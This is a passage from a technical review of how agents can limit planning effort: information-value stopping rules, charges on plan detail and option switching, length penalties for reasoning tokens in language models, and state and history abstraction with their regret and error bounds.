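Suppose option A is worth 5, and option B is worth either 7 or 1 with equal probability. B is worth 4 on average, so an agent that doesn't plan takes A and gets 5. An agent that first works out what B is worth takes B when it is worth 7 and A otherwise, for an average of 6. Planning gains 1 on average, so the agent should plan only if it costs less than 1. In general,

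value of planning = E[value of the best option after planning] − value of the best option before planning

Planning helps only when it changes the agent's mind. If A were worth 8, the gain would be zero, because B could never beat it. If A were worth 4, the same as B's average, the gain would be 1.5. If A were worth 5 and B either 5.5 or 2.5, the gain would be only 0.25. Planning helps most when the options look about equally good and at least one is very uncertain.

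Now suppose that A is worth 5 in half of an agent's decisions and 8 in the other half, and that the penalty for planning is 0.6. An agent that always plans gains 0.5 per decision on average but loses 0.6 to the penalty, so it would do better never to plan. An agent that plans only when A is worth 5 gains a net 0.2 per decision on average, which no fixed planning depth can achieve.

### Thinking one step further in a given direction

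*Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) applies this calculation to tree search. The agent simulates a few steps along each path and then uses a habitual value, which it has estimated from past experience, for everything beyond. It stores each habitual value as a mean and a standard deviation because these estimates can be unreliable.

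When the agent simulates one more step along a path, the habitual value moves one step further into the future and counts for less. If the path's value had a standard deviation of σ, it now has one of γσ. The mean can move up or down. The agent can't know in advance which way it will move, but under the model's assumptions the change follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s = σ√(1−γ²). The value of the extra step is then

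s φ(d/s) − d Φ(−d/s)

where d is the gap between this path's mean and that of its best rival, and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal.

For example, suppose γ is 0.95 and the best path has a mean of 5. Extending a path with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3 is worth about 0.07. If the standard deviation is 6, extending it is worth 0.35. If the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 3, extending it is worth less than 0.001, because the path would almost certainly still rank below the best one.

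The agent computes this value for every path and extends the path with the highest value if that value exceeds the reward it would give up during the extension. Otherwise, it stops planning and acts. Because the agent earns nothing while it plans, the reward it gives up is the time one extension takes multiplied by its average reward per unit of time. The agent therefore gives up more reward for the same extension in an environment where rewards come quickly.

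This rule predicts two behaviours that psychologists have observed. As an agent gains experience, its habitual values become more certain and further planning is worth less, so it shifts from planning to habit. People also tend to stop considering a sequence of moves once it starts with a large loss. The rule predicts this because a large loss makes the path unlikely to turn out best, whereas earlier work treated the behaviour as a reflex. In simulations of a task with losses of various sizes, the agent abandoned such paths more often as the loss grew, as people had done.

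The simulations tested how the agent chooses where to search better than how it decides when to stop. In a 7 by 7 grid, an agent without experience searched almost evenly in all directions, and one with ten practice runs from each cell searched mainly towards the goal. But Sezener and colleagues set the number of extensions in advance or drew it at random, so the agent never used the stopping rule. They suggest this may be why the simulated agent found the best sequence more often than people did when only two moves were needed.

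When γ is 1, the formula also makes further planning worth nothing, because only discounting reduces uncertainty in this version of the model. This is odd, since a chess player who looks further ahead usually gets a better estimate even without discounting. Sezener and colleagues acknowledge this and give a more general formula, but their simulations use the discounting version, and they only consider deterministic environments.

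### Paying for the detail in a plan

A plan can also be vague in some places and specific in others. Someone packing for a flight needs to decide when to call a car, but not which way to turn after airport security. In *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2020) charge an agent for the detail in its plan.

From its current state s, the agent simulates what it would do in every other state s̃. It assigns each simulated state a level of attention b(s̃) and plans to take each action there with probability

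π̃(a|s̃) ∝ exp(b(s̃) Q̃(s̃,a))

where Q̃ is the action's value under the plan. With zero attention, the plan leaves the choice in that state entirely open. With a lot of attention, it settles on the best action. The cost of the plan is the sum, over all simulated states, of the divergence between the planned distribution and an even spread over the actions. A choice left open therefore adds nothing.

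The agent then chooses its attention levels to maximise

Σ π̃(a|s) [r(s,a) + γ E V(s′)] − λ Σ D(π̃(·|s̃)‖uniform)

The first sum runs over the actions in the current state, and the second over all simulated states. V(s′) is the best value of the same objective in the next state, so it already includes the penalty for planning done there. The agent can therefore put off working out a detail while accounting for the penalty of doing it later.

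Unlike the charges on policy complexity, this one applies to choices that the agent only simulates, including some in states it never reaches. It also covers the whole plan again at every step, because Ho and colleagues always use a uniform distribution over actions as the default. The formulation allows other defaults. If the default were the plan from the previous step, the charge would cover only changes to that plan.

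In a grid of four rooms connected by doorways, with a goal in one corner, the best plans were most specific at the doorways on the way to the goal and in cells that the agent would reach soon. Raising λ made the plans less specific and lowered the reward, so reward plotted against planning cost gives a curve like the reward-complexity curve.

#### Do people plan this way?

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2019, *Optimal planning to plan*) tested the model by measuring how long people took to move, assuming that more planning takes more time. Forty people moved through a 9 by 9 grid with obstacles on one side. There were 227 shortest routes to the goal from the corner on the open side but only 27 from the corner on the obstructed side, so starting from the obstructed corner required a more specific plan. People took longer to make their first move from that corner, as the model predicts, but most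 theories of planning would probably also predict that obstacles slow people down.

In the 2020 paper's first experiment, 50 people each solved 50 mazes, and the researchers tried to predict the time before the first move from the model's planning cost and seven other measures. These included the length of the shortest route, the number of turns, and the number of cells that A*, a standard search algorithm, explores. Planning cost was the best predictor, since removing it from the statistical model worsened the fit more than removing any other measure did, although several others also helped. On its own, planning cost explained only 12 percent of the variation in average response time between mazes.

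The second experiment tested the content of people's plans more directly. Sixty participants each steered a marker through mazes, and in half of the rounds the marker vanished partway through and reappeared somewhere else. Participants should have known quickly what to do next if their plan already included the new position. The divergence between the model's plans for the old and new positions predicted the delay after the jump well, while the alternatives based on ordinary planning did not.

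Accounting for the distance that the marker had jumped made the result much weaker. The test statistic for the model fell from 24.7 to 4.8, still statistically significant, while the statistic for distance was 15.8. A longer jump may simply take longer to notice and follow on the screen. The first experiment is therefore the stronger evidence, though response time is still only an indirect measure of what people planned.

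### Charging for each new decision

An agent can also plan less by making fewer decisions. An option is an action that lasts for several steps, such as "walk to the door". It has its own policy and a rule for when to end. In theory, the agent deliberates only when it chooses an option and then follows that option's policy with little further thought.

Without some encouragement, however, learned options tend to shrink until they last a single step. An agent that can reconsider at every step never loses reward by doing so, if reconsidering is free. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, therefore subtract a deliberation cost λ whenever an option ends. (They write η for this cost.) If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its average cost per step is

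λ(1 − γκ)

With γ at 0.99, an option that always ends after one step incurs a penalty of λ per step, and one that continues with probability 0.9 incurs about 0.11λ per step.

The problem is first stated with a ceiling on total deliberation cost. A penalty, λ, then replaces the ceiling, because the constrained problem takes a lot of computation to solve and doesn't fit the learning method. The penalty acts as a margin in the learning rule. Without it, an agent learns to end an option whenever choosing again has a higher expected value than continuing, whereas with it, the difference must be more than λ.

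Future deliberation costs can have a separate discount factor from rewards. If this factor is zero, the agent considers only the immediate cost of ending an option, and won't make an extra decision now to avoid several later. Harb and colleagues tested this version on four Atari games, along with one that discounts costs and rewards equally. The scores here are from the version that counts only the immediate cost.

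| Cost of ending an option | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

Without the cost, the agents soon ended every option after one step. The cost made options last longer, and in Amidar, where the player moves through a maze, they ended mainly at intersections. A moderate cost also raised the score in all four games. But when the agent took future costs into account, its scores varied erratically with the size of the cost. In Hero, for example, it scored 0 at a cost of 0.005 and 19,745 at 0.03. Harb and colleagues give one score per setting and no measure of spread, so chance could explain much of the difference between scores. A3C, the standard algorithm they built on, has higher published scores in three of the games, though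 under different starting conditions.

Their agent also doesn't save any computation. Its network still evaluates at every step whether to end the current option, so λ represents a penalty for computation that the program still does.

#### A cost that depends on the alternatives

A fixed deliberation cost, like other fixed penalties, has to be tuned to the size of the rewards. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) instead sets the cost in each state to the amount by which the current option beats the best alternative, or to zero if it doesn't. An agent maximising its reward would learn to set this cost to zero, because the cost can only lower the total. A separate part of the training therefore fits the cost to the estimated gap.

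They trained agents in a four-room grid with ten random seeds per method. Agents with the new cost reached the goal in 19 steps on average, compared with 27 without any cost, 30 to 33 with a fixed cost, and 69 with a cost that depends on how long the option has lasted. That last group kept their options the longest, about 27 steps, so longer options are not necessarily better. In another task, where a ball rolls around obstacles, they moved the goal after 250 episodes. Over the next ten episodes, agents with the new cost succeeded 52 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for agents with a fixed cost. Results varied a lot between seeds, with standard deviations of 27 and 38 percentage points.

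This penalty is highest where the current option is clearly best and the agent already has little reason to switch. It seems to work by preventing noise in training from making agents drop good options. That is useful, but the penalty no longer represents the computation the agent uses to deliberate.

### Deciding how much to plan also takes effort

An agent takes time to calculate whether further planning is worthwhile. If the designer charges for that calculation too, the agent has to decide whether the calculation is worth doing, and so on without end. In practice, every method stops this regress by not charging for some of the computation.

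Sezener and colleagues keep the uncharged calculation small. It needs only the mean and uncertainty of each path and the means of the two best paths, all of which the agent already has, and it can reuse most earlier results. To keep it small, they assume that the agent will act immediately after the next extension, which can make it stop planning too early. Suppose that A is worth 5, and B is worth 8 if two independent conditions both hold and 0 otherwise. Each condition holds half the time, so B is worth 2 on average. If the agent checked one condition and found that it held, B's average would rise only to 4, and the agent would still choose A. It therefore gives a single check no value and takes A, although checking both conditions would gain 0.75 on average. To avoid such mistakes, the agent would have to compare whole sequences of extensions, but Sezener and colleagues point out that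 finding the best sequence is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method for it.

Ho and colleagues leave much more computation unpenalized. Their algorithm adjusts the attention levels 200 times, and each time it runs 100 rounds of planning over every pair of actual and simulated states. The agent is penalized only for the detail in the resulting plan. The model therefore describes which plan is best if finding it takes no effort, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to find that plan.

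Harb and colleagues' agent learns during training when to reconsider, using the effects of many past decisions. Language models that reason before they answer can learn in the same way how long to reason.

### Charging language models for reasoning tokens

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer, and the amount it writes is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, usually with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The simplest charge subtracts a fixed amount per token:

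reward = 1 if correct, else 0, minus λ × number of tokens

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tests this on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, with a penalty λ of 0.005 per token. After 50 training steps, the average answer to problems from GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, shrank from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and accuracy fell from 53.9 to 35.6 percent. The average reward after the penalty still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because the penalty for a 200-token answer is as large as the reward for a correct one. This penalty was too large for anyone who cares mainly about accuracy, but the result doesn't show that penalizing tokens always makes a model less accurate.

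No single penalty suits every problem, though. Suppose that a hard problem takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, which lead to the right answer 40 percent of the time. At 0.00005 per token, the penalty is 0.5 and the expected reward is only 0.4, so the model does better to guess immediately. The same rate takes only 0.05 off the reward when the model uses 1,000 unnecessary tokens on an easy problem. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a uniform penalty for each reasoning step greatly reduced accuracy on hard problems such as those from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

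#### Charges that protect accuracy

In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) give wrong answers a reward of 0 and give correct answers more reward if they are shorter than other correct answers to the same problem. The model therefore isn't penalized for using long reasoning on hard problems that need it, and it can't gain by giving a short wrong answer. A single setting controls how much length matters. In tests on two open models, they found that this method greatly reduced the computation needed to run the models and preserved most of their accuracy.

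*Stepwise Penalization* puts the penalty on the reasoning steps that contribute least to the answer. Answers averaged 3,486 tokens with this method and 4,676 tokens when the researchers spread the total penalty evenly over the steps. Accuracy was 53.4 percent in both cases. This method comes closest to the calculation at the start of the section, because it discourages the steps least likely to change the outcome.

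*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* applies a discount factor to the tokens, which is similar to a small penalty for each one. With a discount factor of 0.9999, a correct answer is worth 0.90 after 1,000 tokens and 0.61 after 5,000. Unlike a large enough penalty per token, a discount can't make a correct answer worth less than a wrong one.

#### A hard limit with better training

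The strongest results here come from setting a limit on answer length instead of penalizing every token. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) write the reward as R′ = R + L, where R is the reward for a correct answer and L is the length penalty. They use the simplest penalty, which reduces the reward to zero for any answer over a limit, such as 4,000 tokens. With their full training method, a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave answers that were over 70 percent shorter, with no loss of accuracy.

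Liu and colleagues argue that earlier attempts lost accuracy because of the training algorithm, not the length penalty. The usual algorithm has the model answer each question several times and scores each answer relative to the others. Early in training, nearly half of the questions gave no useful signal because all 16 answers got zero reward, mostly for being too long. The length limit also made the scores noisier, and the model stopped trying varied lines of reasoning too soon. The researchers corrected for each of these problems, for instance by replacing questions on which every answer got the same reward. More elaborate length penalties then brought no further overall improvement and only let the researchers choose a different balance between length and accuracy.

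Adapting the limit to the question still helped. Tightening it for questions that the model already answered reliably shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's answers by another 11 percent and a smaller model's by 15 percent. With a small training set, answers became 55 percent shorter, but accuracy fell on some tasks. Combining the trained model's weights with the original's restored the accuracy and kept answers 47 percent shorter.

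Companies already use such charges in products. Meta trained its Muse Spark model to maximise correctness with a penalty on thinking time, according to the company's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). On some tests, including AIME, the model's reasoning grew longer during training, then became much shorter, and then grew again as its performance improved further. Meta gives neither the formula for the penalty nor its effect on accuracy.

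#### What tokens measure

Tokens measure how much reasoning a model writes before it answers, and each one takes computation to produce. In this sense, a charge per token is a charge for thinking time, like the one in Sezener and colleagues' model. It is not a charge for planning depth, because a model may use a thousand tokens to compare several approaches to a problem, follow one approach a long way, or repeat the same calculation.

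At least some of the tokens seem to be a kind of search. Liu and colleagues found that words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often mark a change of approach, are more common in longer answers. In *ShorterBetter*, Yi et al. (2025) trained models to give answers 50 to 80 percent shorter without reducing accuracy, and report that the models repeated themselves less, checked their work less often and explored fewer alternatives. The token count alone doesn't show how much of the reduction came from less repetition and how much from less comparison of alternatives.

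Limiting the reasoning in each answer does not necessarily reduce the system's total reasoning, because the model can produce more answers. Liu and colleagues ran their shorter-reasoning model several times in parallel and got more AIME problems right than the original model did in the same amount of time. A penalty on tokens also does not penalize any reasoning that the network does without writing out steps.

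## Learning a simplified model of the environment

Penalties on planning change how much an agent uses its world model. A designer can also change the model itself by making it coarser, so that it distinguishes fewer states. A coarser model needs less memory and data, and each round of planning takes less computation, but the model can leave out a distinction that the agent needs.

### Which states an agent may merge

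Suppose the eleven-cell grid from the opening section also has a lamp that switches on and off at random. The environment now has 22 states, one for each combination of cell and lamp setting. The agent can merge each pair of states that differ only in the lamp, because the lamp affects neither the rewards nor where a move leads.

Now suppose that the lamp stays on or off for a whole episode and shows where the reward is. When it is on, the top right cell gives 1 and the cell below gives −1. When it is off, the two rewards are swapped. If both cases are equally likely, an agent that sees the lamp earns about 0.97 on average. If the agent merges the lamp states, either cell is as likely to give −1 as 1, and no policy earns more than zero on average.

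In the random-lamp grid, the merged states satisfy a condition that researchers call bisimulation. Two states s and u may share a block only if, for every action a and every block C,

r(s,a) = r(u,a) and Σ T(s′|s,a) = Σ T(s′|u,a)

where both sums run over the states s′ in C. In words, each action must give the same reward in both states and the same probability of moving into each block. An agent that knows only the block can then predict all future rewards as well as one that knows the exact state. A state abstraction with this property is exact.

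Bisimulation can be stricter than an agent needs. Suppose the lamp affects only the reward in the top right cell, which is 1 when the lamp is on and 0.8 when it is off. Bisimulation keeps the lamp states separate because their rewards differ. But the best route is the same in both cases, so an agent that merges them loses no reward. Merging only makes its predictions less accurate. The agent predicts a value of 0.86 from the start, while the true value is 0.96 with the lamp on and 0.77 with it off.

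Value equivalence is a looser standard that compares world models by their effect on values. A simplified model with rewards r̃ and transitions T̃ is value equivalent to the environment, for a given set of value functions V, if

r̃(s,a) + γ Σ T̃(s′|s,a) V(s′) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

for every state, action and V in the set. (One can also restrict the actions to those of a given set of policies.) For example, suppose a move leads with equal probability to a cell worth 1 and a cell worth 0. A model in which the move always leads to a third cell, worth 0.5, is wrong about where the agent ends up but right about the value. If the goal moves and the three cells are now worth 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9, the same model predicts 0.9 instead of 0.4. A model that is accurate for few value functions can be very simple, but the agent can't safely reuse it for new goals. MuZero's world model follows a similar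 idea, since it predicts rewards and values and not what the agent will see.

Merging states alone also misses a common kind of regularity. In a corridor of five cells with the goal in the middle, the cells on either side of the goal are mirror images, but bisimulation can't merge them because moving right reaches the goal from the left cell and leads away from it from the right cell. An abstraction that also relabels the actions as "towards the goal" and "away from it" needs only three states. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, gives the example of walking, where "advance the free leg" is a command to the right leg or the left leg depending on which one is on the ground. Researchers call an exact abstraction of this kind an MDP homomorphism.

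### The cost of an inexact abstraction

When an abstraction merges states that differ, more learning may not recover the lost reward. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, prove this for tasks with episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. They measure the difference between merged states as

ε = H η_R + ½ H² η_P

where η_R is the largest difference in reward between two merged states under the same action, and η_P is the largest total difference in their probabilities of moving to each block. The reward difference can recur at every step, which explains the factor H. A difference in transitions can also recur at every step, and each time it can affect all the rewards that follow, which explains H². If ε is zero, the abstraction is exact.

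They measure the agent's loss as regret, the total reward by which it falls short of an optimal policy over K episodes. For any agent that acts through an abstraction with X blocks, there is some task where the regret is at least proportional to

ε̄K + H√(XK)

where ε̄ is the largest ε that the tasks under consideration may have. The square-root term is the cost of learning, and its average per episode shrinks towards zero. The other term grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode never falls below a fixed amount.

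Kandemir and Çelikok also show that a standard algorithm, UCBVI, comes close to this limit without being given ε. UCBVI adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried. With A actions, its regret grows at most like εK + H√(XAHK), leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms.

Suppose a task has 10,000 states, 4 actions and episodes of 10 steps, and an abstraction groups the states into 100 blocks. States in the same block differ in reward by up to 0.01 and in transition probabilities by up to 0.002, so ε is 0.2 per episode, out of a possible reward of 10. After a million episodes, the formula gives about 0.8 million for the abstract agent and 6.3 million for one that learns about every state separately. The abstract agent keeps its advantage until about 810 million episodes, when the accumulated abstraction error outweighs the benefit of having fewer states to learn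 about. These numbers compare upper bounds without their constants, so the exact crossover means little. But as with a short planning horizon, a coarse model is better when data are scarce, because each block pools the data from all its states, and a finer one becomes better as data accumulate.

The lower bound applies only to the worst task for a given ε. Some inexact abstractions lose no reward, as in the example of the lamp that changes the reward from 1 to 0.8.

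#### Learning which states to merge

These results assume that the agent is given the abstraction. Kandemir and Çelikok show that when the agent may have to choose among all possible ways of grouping the states, its regret can again be at least proportional to H√(SK), where S is the full number of states. So in the worst case, abstraction reduces regret only if the agent knows something in advance about which groupings make sense.

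How the agent judges a grouping also matters. One approach scores an abstraction by how well the agent can predict the next block from the current one. Some recent systems learn representations in a similar way, by predicting their own compressed version of the next observation rather than the observation itself. But a coarse abstraction can score very well because it makes prediction easy. At the extreme, an agent that puts every state into one block always predicts the next block correctly. Kandemir and Çelikok construct a task in which an agent using this criterion keeps an abstraction that merges states with different best actions. The data it collects never contradict the abstraction, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

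Predicting the full observation causes a different problem for an agent that seeks information. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, an agent chooses actions for both their reward and the information they are likely to bring. If the agent is curious about what the states in a block look like, it can prefer a worse action because that action leads to many different-looking states. Its regret then grows linearly with the number of episodes until that number is comparable to the number of states.

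The GOLF algorithm avoids both problems by judging each candidate abstraction by its value predictions. Its regret grows only with the square root of the number of steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the candidates include an exact abstraction and rewards depend only on the block. This supports the idea behind value equivalence, that a simplified model should be accurate about what affects reward.

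### Abstraction as compression

Exact abstractions are rare, so a designer usually has to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Rate-distortion theory describes this trade-off, where the rate is the mutual information I(S;S̄) between the actual state S and the abstract state S̄.

The choice of distortion determines what the abstraction preserves. In *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning* (2019), Abel and colleagues consider an agent that learns from an expert. They use a version of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to compute an abstraction that keeps as little information about the state as possible while preserving the expert's behaviour.

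For example, an expert on the grid's best route goes up in two cells and right in three. An agent can copy this behaviour by grouping the cells into two blocks, one for each move. The block carries 0.97 bits of information, compared with 2.32 bits for the exact cell. But the two blocks make a poor world model. Moving right ends the episode from only one of the three cells in the "right" block, and the agent can't tell which of them it is in. It could repeat the expert's route but couldn't plan a new one if the goal moved.

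If an agent sees only its abstract state, the rate also limits its policy complexity. Its actions can't depend on information that the abstract state doesn't contain, so the agent with two blocks uses at most 0.97 bits of state information per decision. But an agent with a very simple policy may still have a detailed world model.

*Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) applies rate-distortion theory to the choice of what an agent should learn about its environment. The agent can look for the simplest model that keeps the loss below a tolerated level, or for the best model that fits within a given capacity. Suppose there are 32 corridors with 32 doors each. One door gives a reward of 1, the other doors in its corridor give 0.9, and doors in all other corridors give nothing. Learning which door is best takes 10 bits, while learning which corridor it is in takes 5. An agent that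 tolerates a loss of 0.1 needs to learn only the corridor, and an agent with a capacity of 5 bits can do no better than learning the corridor.

### Refining the abstraction while the agent learns

Rosas proposes that an agent start with a coarse abstraction and refine it once the error from incomplete learning is no larger than the error from the abstraction. The method merges both states and actions. An encoder gives each state a probability of belonging to each abstract state, so a cell near a doorway might count as "left room" with probability 0.7 and as "doorway" with probability 0.3. A second encoder does the same for actions, with probabilities that depend on the state. Decoders map the abstract states and actions back to actual ones, and the abstract world model averages the rewards and transitions of the actual states and actions it represents.

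#### Measuring the abstraction error

To measure how much a merger loses, Rosas uses a distance between pairs of states and actions:

d((s,a),(u,b)) = |r(s,a) − r(u,b)| + γ W(T(·|s,a), T(·|u,b))

The W term, the Wasserstein distance, compares where the two actions lead. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution over next states into the other. The distance between next states depends on their own rewards and successors, so one computes d by repeated updates, much as in value iteration. Two states are bisimilar when every action in one has distance zero from the same action in the other.

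For the lamp that changes the reward from 1 to 0.8, the distance between the two lamp states is 0.2 in the cell beside the goal and 0.19 at the start. For the lamp that shows where the reward is, the distance at the start is 1.94. Merging the lamp states is much more dangerous in the second case, and the distances correctly reflect this.

To compare two states whose action labels may differ, one matches each action in either state with the most similar action in the other, then takes the largest distance between matched actions. The mirror-image cells in the corridor then have distance zero. The abstraction error is the expected distance between a state and its reconstruction after encoding and decoding, maximized over all original states.

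#### The bound

Rosas proves that the largest error in the agent's value estimates is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

The learning error is the largest change that one more update would make to the values in the abstract problem. It is zero once the agent has solved that problem completely.

The proof starts from the fact that each Bellman update multiplies the error in the value estimates by at most γ. So if another update would change the estimates by at most x, they are off by at most x/(1−γ). Rosas then splits x into the part due to the agent not having finished solving the abstract problem and the part due to the abstraction replacing some states with others.

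If γ is 0.9, the learning error is 0.05 and the abstraction error is 0.2, the bound is 0.25/0.1, or 2.5. Further learning within the same abstraction can lower it only to 2.0. If the agent instead refines the abstraction until its error is 0.05, with the learning error unchanged, the bound falls to 1.0. The rule switches to a finer abstraction when the two errors are equal. If both are 0.2, for example, the bound is 4.0, and further learning within the same abstraction could at most halve it.

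The bound can be far above the real error. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent treats every cell in the 0.8 version of the grid as if the lamp were on, so the abstraction error is 0.2. Once learning is complete, the agent overestimates the value of the cell beside the goal by 0.2 when the lamp is off, and no other estimate is worse. The bound is 2.0 because it allows for an error of 0.2 at every step forever, but the agent collects the mispredicted reward only once.

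#### Separate prices for states and actions

To produce abstractions at different levels of detail, Rosas minimises

average distortion + λ_S I(S̄;S) + λ_A I(Ā;S,A|S̄)

λ_S is the penalty per unit of information about the state. λ_A is the penalty per unit of additional information that the abstract action Ā keeps about the actual state and action once the abstract state is known. (Rosas writes the same objective with a weight β = 1/λ_S on distortion and a relative weight λ_A/λ_S on action information.) High penalties give coarse abstractions. Another version of the problem sets an upper limit on each kind of information.

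Several older methods are special cases. If the agent keeps its actions unchanged, it compresses only the states, as in ordinary state abstraction. If λ_A is zero, the agent can match actions across states without penalty. If every state and action must belong to exactly one block and the distortion must be zero, the result is an exact abstraction.

The refinement procedure then works as follows.

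1. The agent computes the distances and finds the best abstraction at a high information price.
2. It plans in the abstract problem and tracks how much each update still changes its values.
3. When that change falls below the current distortion, it lowers the price and computes a finer abstraction, starting from the previous one.
4. It transfers its value estimates to the new abstraction and continues, until it reaches the accuracy it wants or runs out of time or memory.

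In the experiments, the agent could also skip a level of detail if its transferred estimates were already accurate enough for that level.

#### Results on small tasks

Rosas tested the method on three standard tasks with known transitions and rewards. In Four Rooms, the agent walks to one of four possible goals. In Taxi, it picks up a passenger and drops them off. In DoorKey, it has to fetch a key to open a door. The table describes the first abstraction in the refinement process that led to an optimal policy. Its size is 2 to the power of the number of bits of information it keeps, so an abstraction that keeps 3 bits is the same size as one with 8 equally used labels.

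| Task | States × actions | Exact abstraction of states and actions | Refined abstraction | States kept | Actions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 416 × 4 | 95% | 32% | 37% | 86% |
| Taxi | 501 × 6 | 33% | 16% | 67% | 24% |
| DoorKey | 233 × 5 | 20% | 13% | 37% | 36% |

Bisimulation on states alone saved nothing in any of the tasks. The refined abstractions were smaller than the exact ones because they could drop differences in value that don't change the best action. The last two columns reflect the structure of the tasks, with most of the saving coming from merging places in Four Rooms and from merging actions in Taxi, where picking up or dropping off a passenger in the wrong place is the same kind of mistake almost everywhere. The coarsest abstractions performed badly in Taxi, and performance improved only once the abstraction kept fairly detailed information.

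The savings look smaller when measured in bits. The Four Rooms abstraction keeps about 9.0 of 10.7 bits, the Taxi abstraction 8.9 of 11.6, and the DoorKey abstraction 7.3 of 10.2. In Four Rooms, about 7.3 of the 9.0 bits are information about the state, although a policy that chooses among four moves can use at most 2 bits per decision. A planner needs more information than the finished policy because it has to know both what to do in each state and where that state leads.

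Rosas also ran the method on rings of two to seven computers, where a machine is more likely to fail if its neighbours are down and the agent can restart one machine at a time. As the ring grew, the abstraction needed a smaller fraction of the full information to reach 99 percent of the best return. The abstract states carried the most information about local patterns of failure, such as which neighbouring machines were down together. They also carried 0.97 bits about the number of failed machines, slightly less than half the uncertainty about it. This suggests that the method learned the ring's local structure rather than just memorising its configurations.

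#### Limits of the evidence

The experiments test a simplified version of the method. They penalize state and action information equally and fit both encoders as one, so they don't show what separate penalties would add. They compare the refinement rule with fixed abstractions but not with other ways of deciding when to refine.

The rule in the experiments also uses the average distortion, while the bound depends on the worst state. If one of the 416 states in Four Rooms had an error of 1 and the rest had none, the average would be 0.0024. The agent would then keep planning within the abstraction long after the bound had stopped improving much. Rosas shows that an average over equally weighted states bounds the worst-case error only when multiplied by the number of states.

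Another problem is that the finished agent chooses actions from its soft abstraction by averaging the abstract values using the exact encoder probabilities for its current state. Those probabilities can reveal much more about the state than an abstract label drawn from them. Suppose that one state gets label 1 with probability 0.51 and another gets it with probability 0.49. A single label carries only about 0.0003 bits of information about the state, but an agent that reads the probabilities can tell the two states apart perfectly. The measured information therefore doesn't limit the complexity of these policies, and an agent that saw only one sampled label might do worse.

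Finally, the agent must know the environment to compute the distances. Four Rooms has about 1.4 million possible comparisons between state-action pairs, and making them all takes far more work than solving such a small task directly. The results show how much detail these tasks require, but not that finding the right abstraction saves computation. As a next step, Rosas suggests estimating both errors from samples.

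### Planning on a map with several resolutions

A model can also be detailed in some places and coarse in others. Robots often need detail mainly near their current position, so a multi-resolution map uses small cells there and larger ones farther away. For example, a square map with 64 cells on each side has 4,096 cells. If the robot keeps the 16 by 16 area around it at full detail and merges the rest into 8 by 8 blocks, the map has 316 cells, and one sweep of value iteration takes about a thirteenth of the work. As the robot moves, the detailed area moves with it, and the robot plans again.

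A coarse block can hide whether a route exists. A wall across an 8 by 8 block fills 8 of its 64 cells, or 12.5 percent. With a gap one cell wide, it fills 10.9 percent. A map that stores only how full each block is makes the two look almost the same, so the robot may plan a route through the closed wall and have to turn back when it arrives. Distances based on rewards and transitions would separate the two blocks. Such a map should therefore keep more detail where it affects the route, even far from the robot.

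### Planning when the agent can't see its state

Planning becomes much harder when the agent receives only partial or noisy observations, because it has to plan for every sequence of observations, or history, it might receive. There are 2,047 histories of up to ten steps with two possible observations per step, and about 1.4 million with four. Merging observations or histories can therefore reduce computation far more than merging states.

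*The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) merges histories that an agent with limited memory cannot tell apart. The agent is a finite-state controller, a program with a few memory states. Its current state determines its action, and each observation can change the state. Two histories belong in the same group if, for every controller of the allowed size, they lead to the same probabilities of future observations up to a fixed horizon. Nixon proves that this is the smallest grouping that preserves everything such controllers can observe. The classical Myhill–Nerode theorem similarly finds the smallest machine that recognises a set of strings, by merging beginnings that no continuation can distinguish.

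The usual example is the Tiger problem. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent can listen for it or open a door. Listening gives a reward of -1 and indicates the correct door 85 percent of the time. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives -100. After hearing the tiger on the left once, the agent will hear it there the next time it listens with probability 0.745. After hearing it on the right once, the probability of hearing it on the left next is 0.255. These probabilities differ by 0.49, so an exact grouping keeps the two histories separate, while a grouping with a tolerance of 0.5 merges them.

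#### What merging histories can lose

If merged histories differ by at most a tolerance ε over a horizon of T steps, a controller's expected reward in the simplified model differs from its real one by at most

L × T × ε

where L measures how strongly rewards can depend on differences between observations. The loss from choosing the best controller in the simplified model can be up to twice that. With exact merging, the simplified model preserves any objective that depends only on what the agent observes and does.

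The reward in the Tiger problem depends on the tiger's location, which the agent never sees directly, so the exact result doesn't apply. L can be as high as 110 in this problem. Over two steps with a tolerance of 0.5, the bound on the difference is also 110, the full gap between the best and worst outcomes of opening a door. Nixon acknowledges that the bound is not useful in this case.

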